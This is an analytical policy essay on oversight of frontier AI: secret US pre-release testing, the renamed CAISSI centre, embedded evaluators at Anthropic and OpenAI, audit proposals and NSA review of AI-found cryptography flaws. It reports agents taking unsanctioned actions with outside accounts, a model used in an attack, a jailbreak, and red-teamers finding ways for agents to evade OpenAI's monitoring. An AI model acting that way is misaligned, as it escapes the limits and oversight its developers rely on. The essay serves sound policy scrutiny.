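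Less than four weeks after GPT-5.6's public release, UK AISI disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts. The American reviewers may have missed this behavior, or seen it and judged it minor. They may also never have looked for it, since the benchmark in the June order measures hacking ability and the order sets up no test for loss of control.

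The review's timing is another weakness. The 30 days end when a company gives the model to partners, so nothing triggers a review of a model that a company keeps for itself, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A company may ask the government about a model still under development, but the order doesn't require it to.

### Rules that only the companies can read

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework that governs these reviews. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that many details remained confidential, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Participating companies can read it. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. A Senate aide who wants to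 know how the government tests AI would therefore have to ask one of the companies under review, or an official willing to talk.

Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". She also pointed out that outsiders can't see who helped shape the framework. They wouldn't know if Nvidia or Meta persuaded the government to drop a test.

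The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the Trump administration's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

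Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's network would help attackers. Companies have trade secrets and might stop cooperating if every fault in an unfinished model became public. Test questions also have to stay private, or developers could train their models on them.

Security concerns don't justify keeping the whole testing framework secret. The government could publish which agency tests for which dangers, how long testing takes, and what happens when a model does badly, while keeping the questions and attack methods classified. The strongest counterargument is that even a list of subjects would show adversaries which dangers the government isn't checking for, but the June order has already revealed that the main subject is hacking.

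### The testing centre and the White House

CAISSI is the part of the government best placed to explain such results to other officials. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn. On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies to all executive departments and agencies. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), most likely because of the order, given the timing.

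NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses "commercial SI systems" for the products that companies already sell, so the new name doesn't mean that the government has found AI to be smarter than people. Officials abroad who read American documents could easily take the term literally.

The centre has had unstable leadership and a small budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That is also one-twentieth of the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's four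 AI agreements.

According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Members of Congress began asking about the reported order in August. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research". That is slightly too broad, because CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of China's Kimi K3 in July, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they couldn't do alone. But CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards is public only through Anthropic.

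In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but their account is consistent with the October report.

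Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Fable 5 episode is a good argument for the supporters' view. None of the officials known to have taken part in the main discussions worked at the centre, and a tester there could have asked whether other models could do the same thing.

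Whether the move does harm depends largely on whether the test results are published. When Lutnick said of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation that "American AI dominates", anyone could check his words against the centre's results. If the results stay private, nobody outside can tell whether a White House summary matches them.

With so little money, the centre also relies on companies to build its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale, which sells evaluation services, ran about 30 frontier models on the test's 600 chemistry questions, whose answers could be used for good or harm. The models answered roughly half correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway.

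The government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale keeps the questions private, both of which are improvements on a company demonstration. But Scale wants more of this work. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Scale therefore has some reason to find models worrying, though probably less reason to skew the results than a developer testing its own model.

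### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

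A month later, OpenAI (November 2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two build tools for studying what happens inside a model. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

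| Arrangement | Who sets the subject | Who sees the results | What the company can keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release | Government agencies, mainly hacking | The agencies and the company | Any model it doesn't submit |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably METR for the most part, given its wide access | The public, after redactions | Details covered by narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | The public, after redactions and possible delays | Confidential details, and anything outside the agreed scope |

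On these terms, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger than OpenAI's, because an evaluator who can look around like an employee may find a problem that nobody thought to list. An agreed scope lets an evaluator investigate one subject thoroughly but can leave a worse problem outside it undetected. OpenAI's advantage is that it uses four organisations with different methods, which are less likely to all miss the same problem.

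The comparison with bank examiners is too generous to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't choose them or ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and it has admitted that it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack partly with a view to not discouraging future invitations. METR also now works at both companies, so an official who reads its reports on each is relying on one organisation's judgment twice.

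Redacted evaluations can still be useful to officials, as long as evaluators can publish their conclusions. In October, for instance, METR criticized Anthropic's monitoring, partly on the basis of examples it couldn't share. Officials who read the criticism can't check those examples, but they learn something Anthropic is unlikely to have volunteered in a briefing.

For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that when they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reported that the company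 now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The report described the system as it stood on 21 July, so the description was three months old when officials could first read it.

Tests like this one reach systems that a pre-release review can miss. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that companies would use their most advanced models internally first and that almost no rules covered this. The July attack showed that the concern was justified. The paper was written for Apollo Research, which now has an agreement with OpenAI to do some of the checking and so has benefited from the concern it raised.

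### Proposals for proper audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose more systematic auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define an audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They argue that publishing more information won't be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and most readers couldn't interpret those details.

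The paper sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels would help officials, who often hear only that "independent experts" have examined a model. That description could cover a week with a public product or a year inside the company, and a model that passes the first could easily fail the second.

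Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes audits, so he isn't a neutral judge of the need for them. A more serious reason for caution comes from accounting, where Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading investors. An AI auditor that depends on a developer for money or access could have the same conflict of interest. A government could reduce this risk by choosing the auditors and charging developers for the audits.

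### A recipient who can check

At the beginning of December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) received the kind of company claim its own experts could test. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) relayed the story.

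The companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA employs many cryptographers, so it can test that assurance, while most officials can only decide how far to trust it. Suppose that breaking a code takes 2^128 steps and a model finds a method that takes 2^100. The new method is 268 million times faster, which would sound alarming in a briefing, but a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to break the code. If the method took 2^70 steps, the same computer would finish in about 20 minutes. An expert who has the method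 can work out which case applies, regardless of whether the company that found it wants publicity.

The agency's cryptographers can also try to improve the attack, identify which government systems use the affected code, and compare the result with what they already secretly knew. They can then ask for something specific. Bessent and his colleagues seem to have had much less evidence when they acted against Fable 5, because there is no public sign that anyone in government had measured how much the jailbreak added to what other models could do.

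Even the NSA can check only what the companies hand over. If a model found ten weaknesses and a company reported six, the agency's experts might never learn of the other four. This is a reason to put evaluators inside the companies even when the government has its own experts.

It is harder to judge whether the NSA was right to ask for a pause. A pause would give people time to replace weak codes before criminals learned to break them. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The NSA also has its own interest in the matter, because it breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it can't exploit a weakness that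 everyone has repaired. A senator who asks the agency whether hospital records are safe will get a much better-informed answer than a company lobbyist could give, but the agency may want some weaknesses to stay secret.
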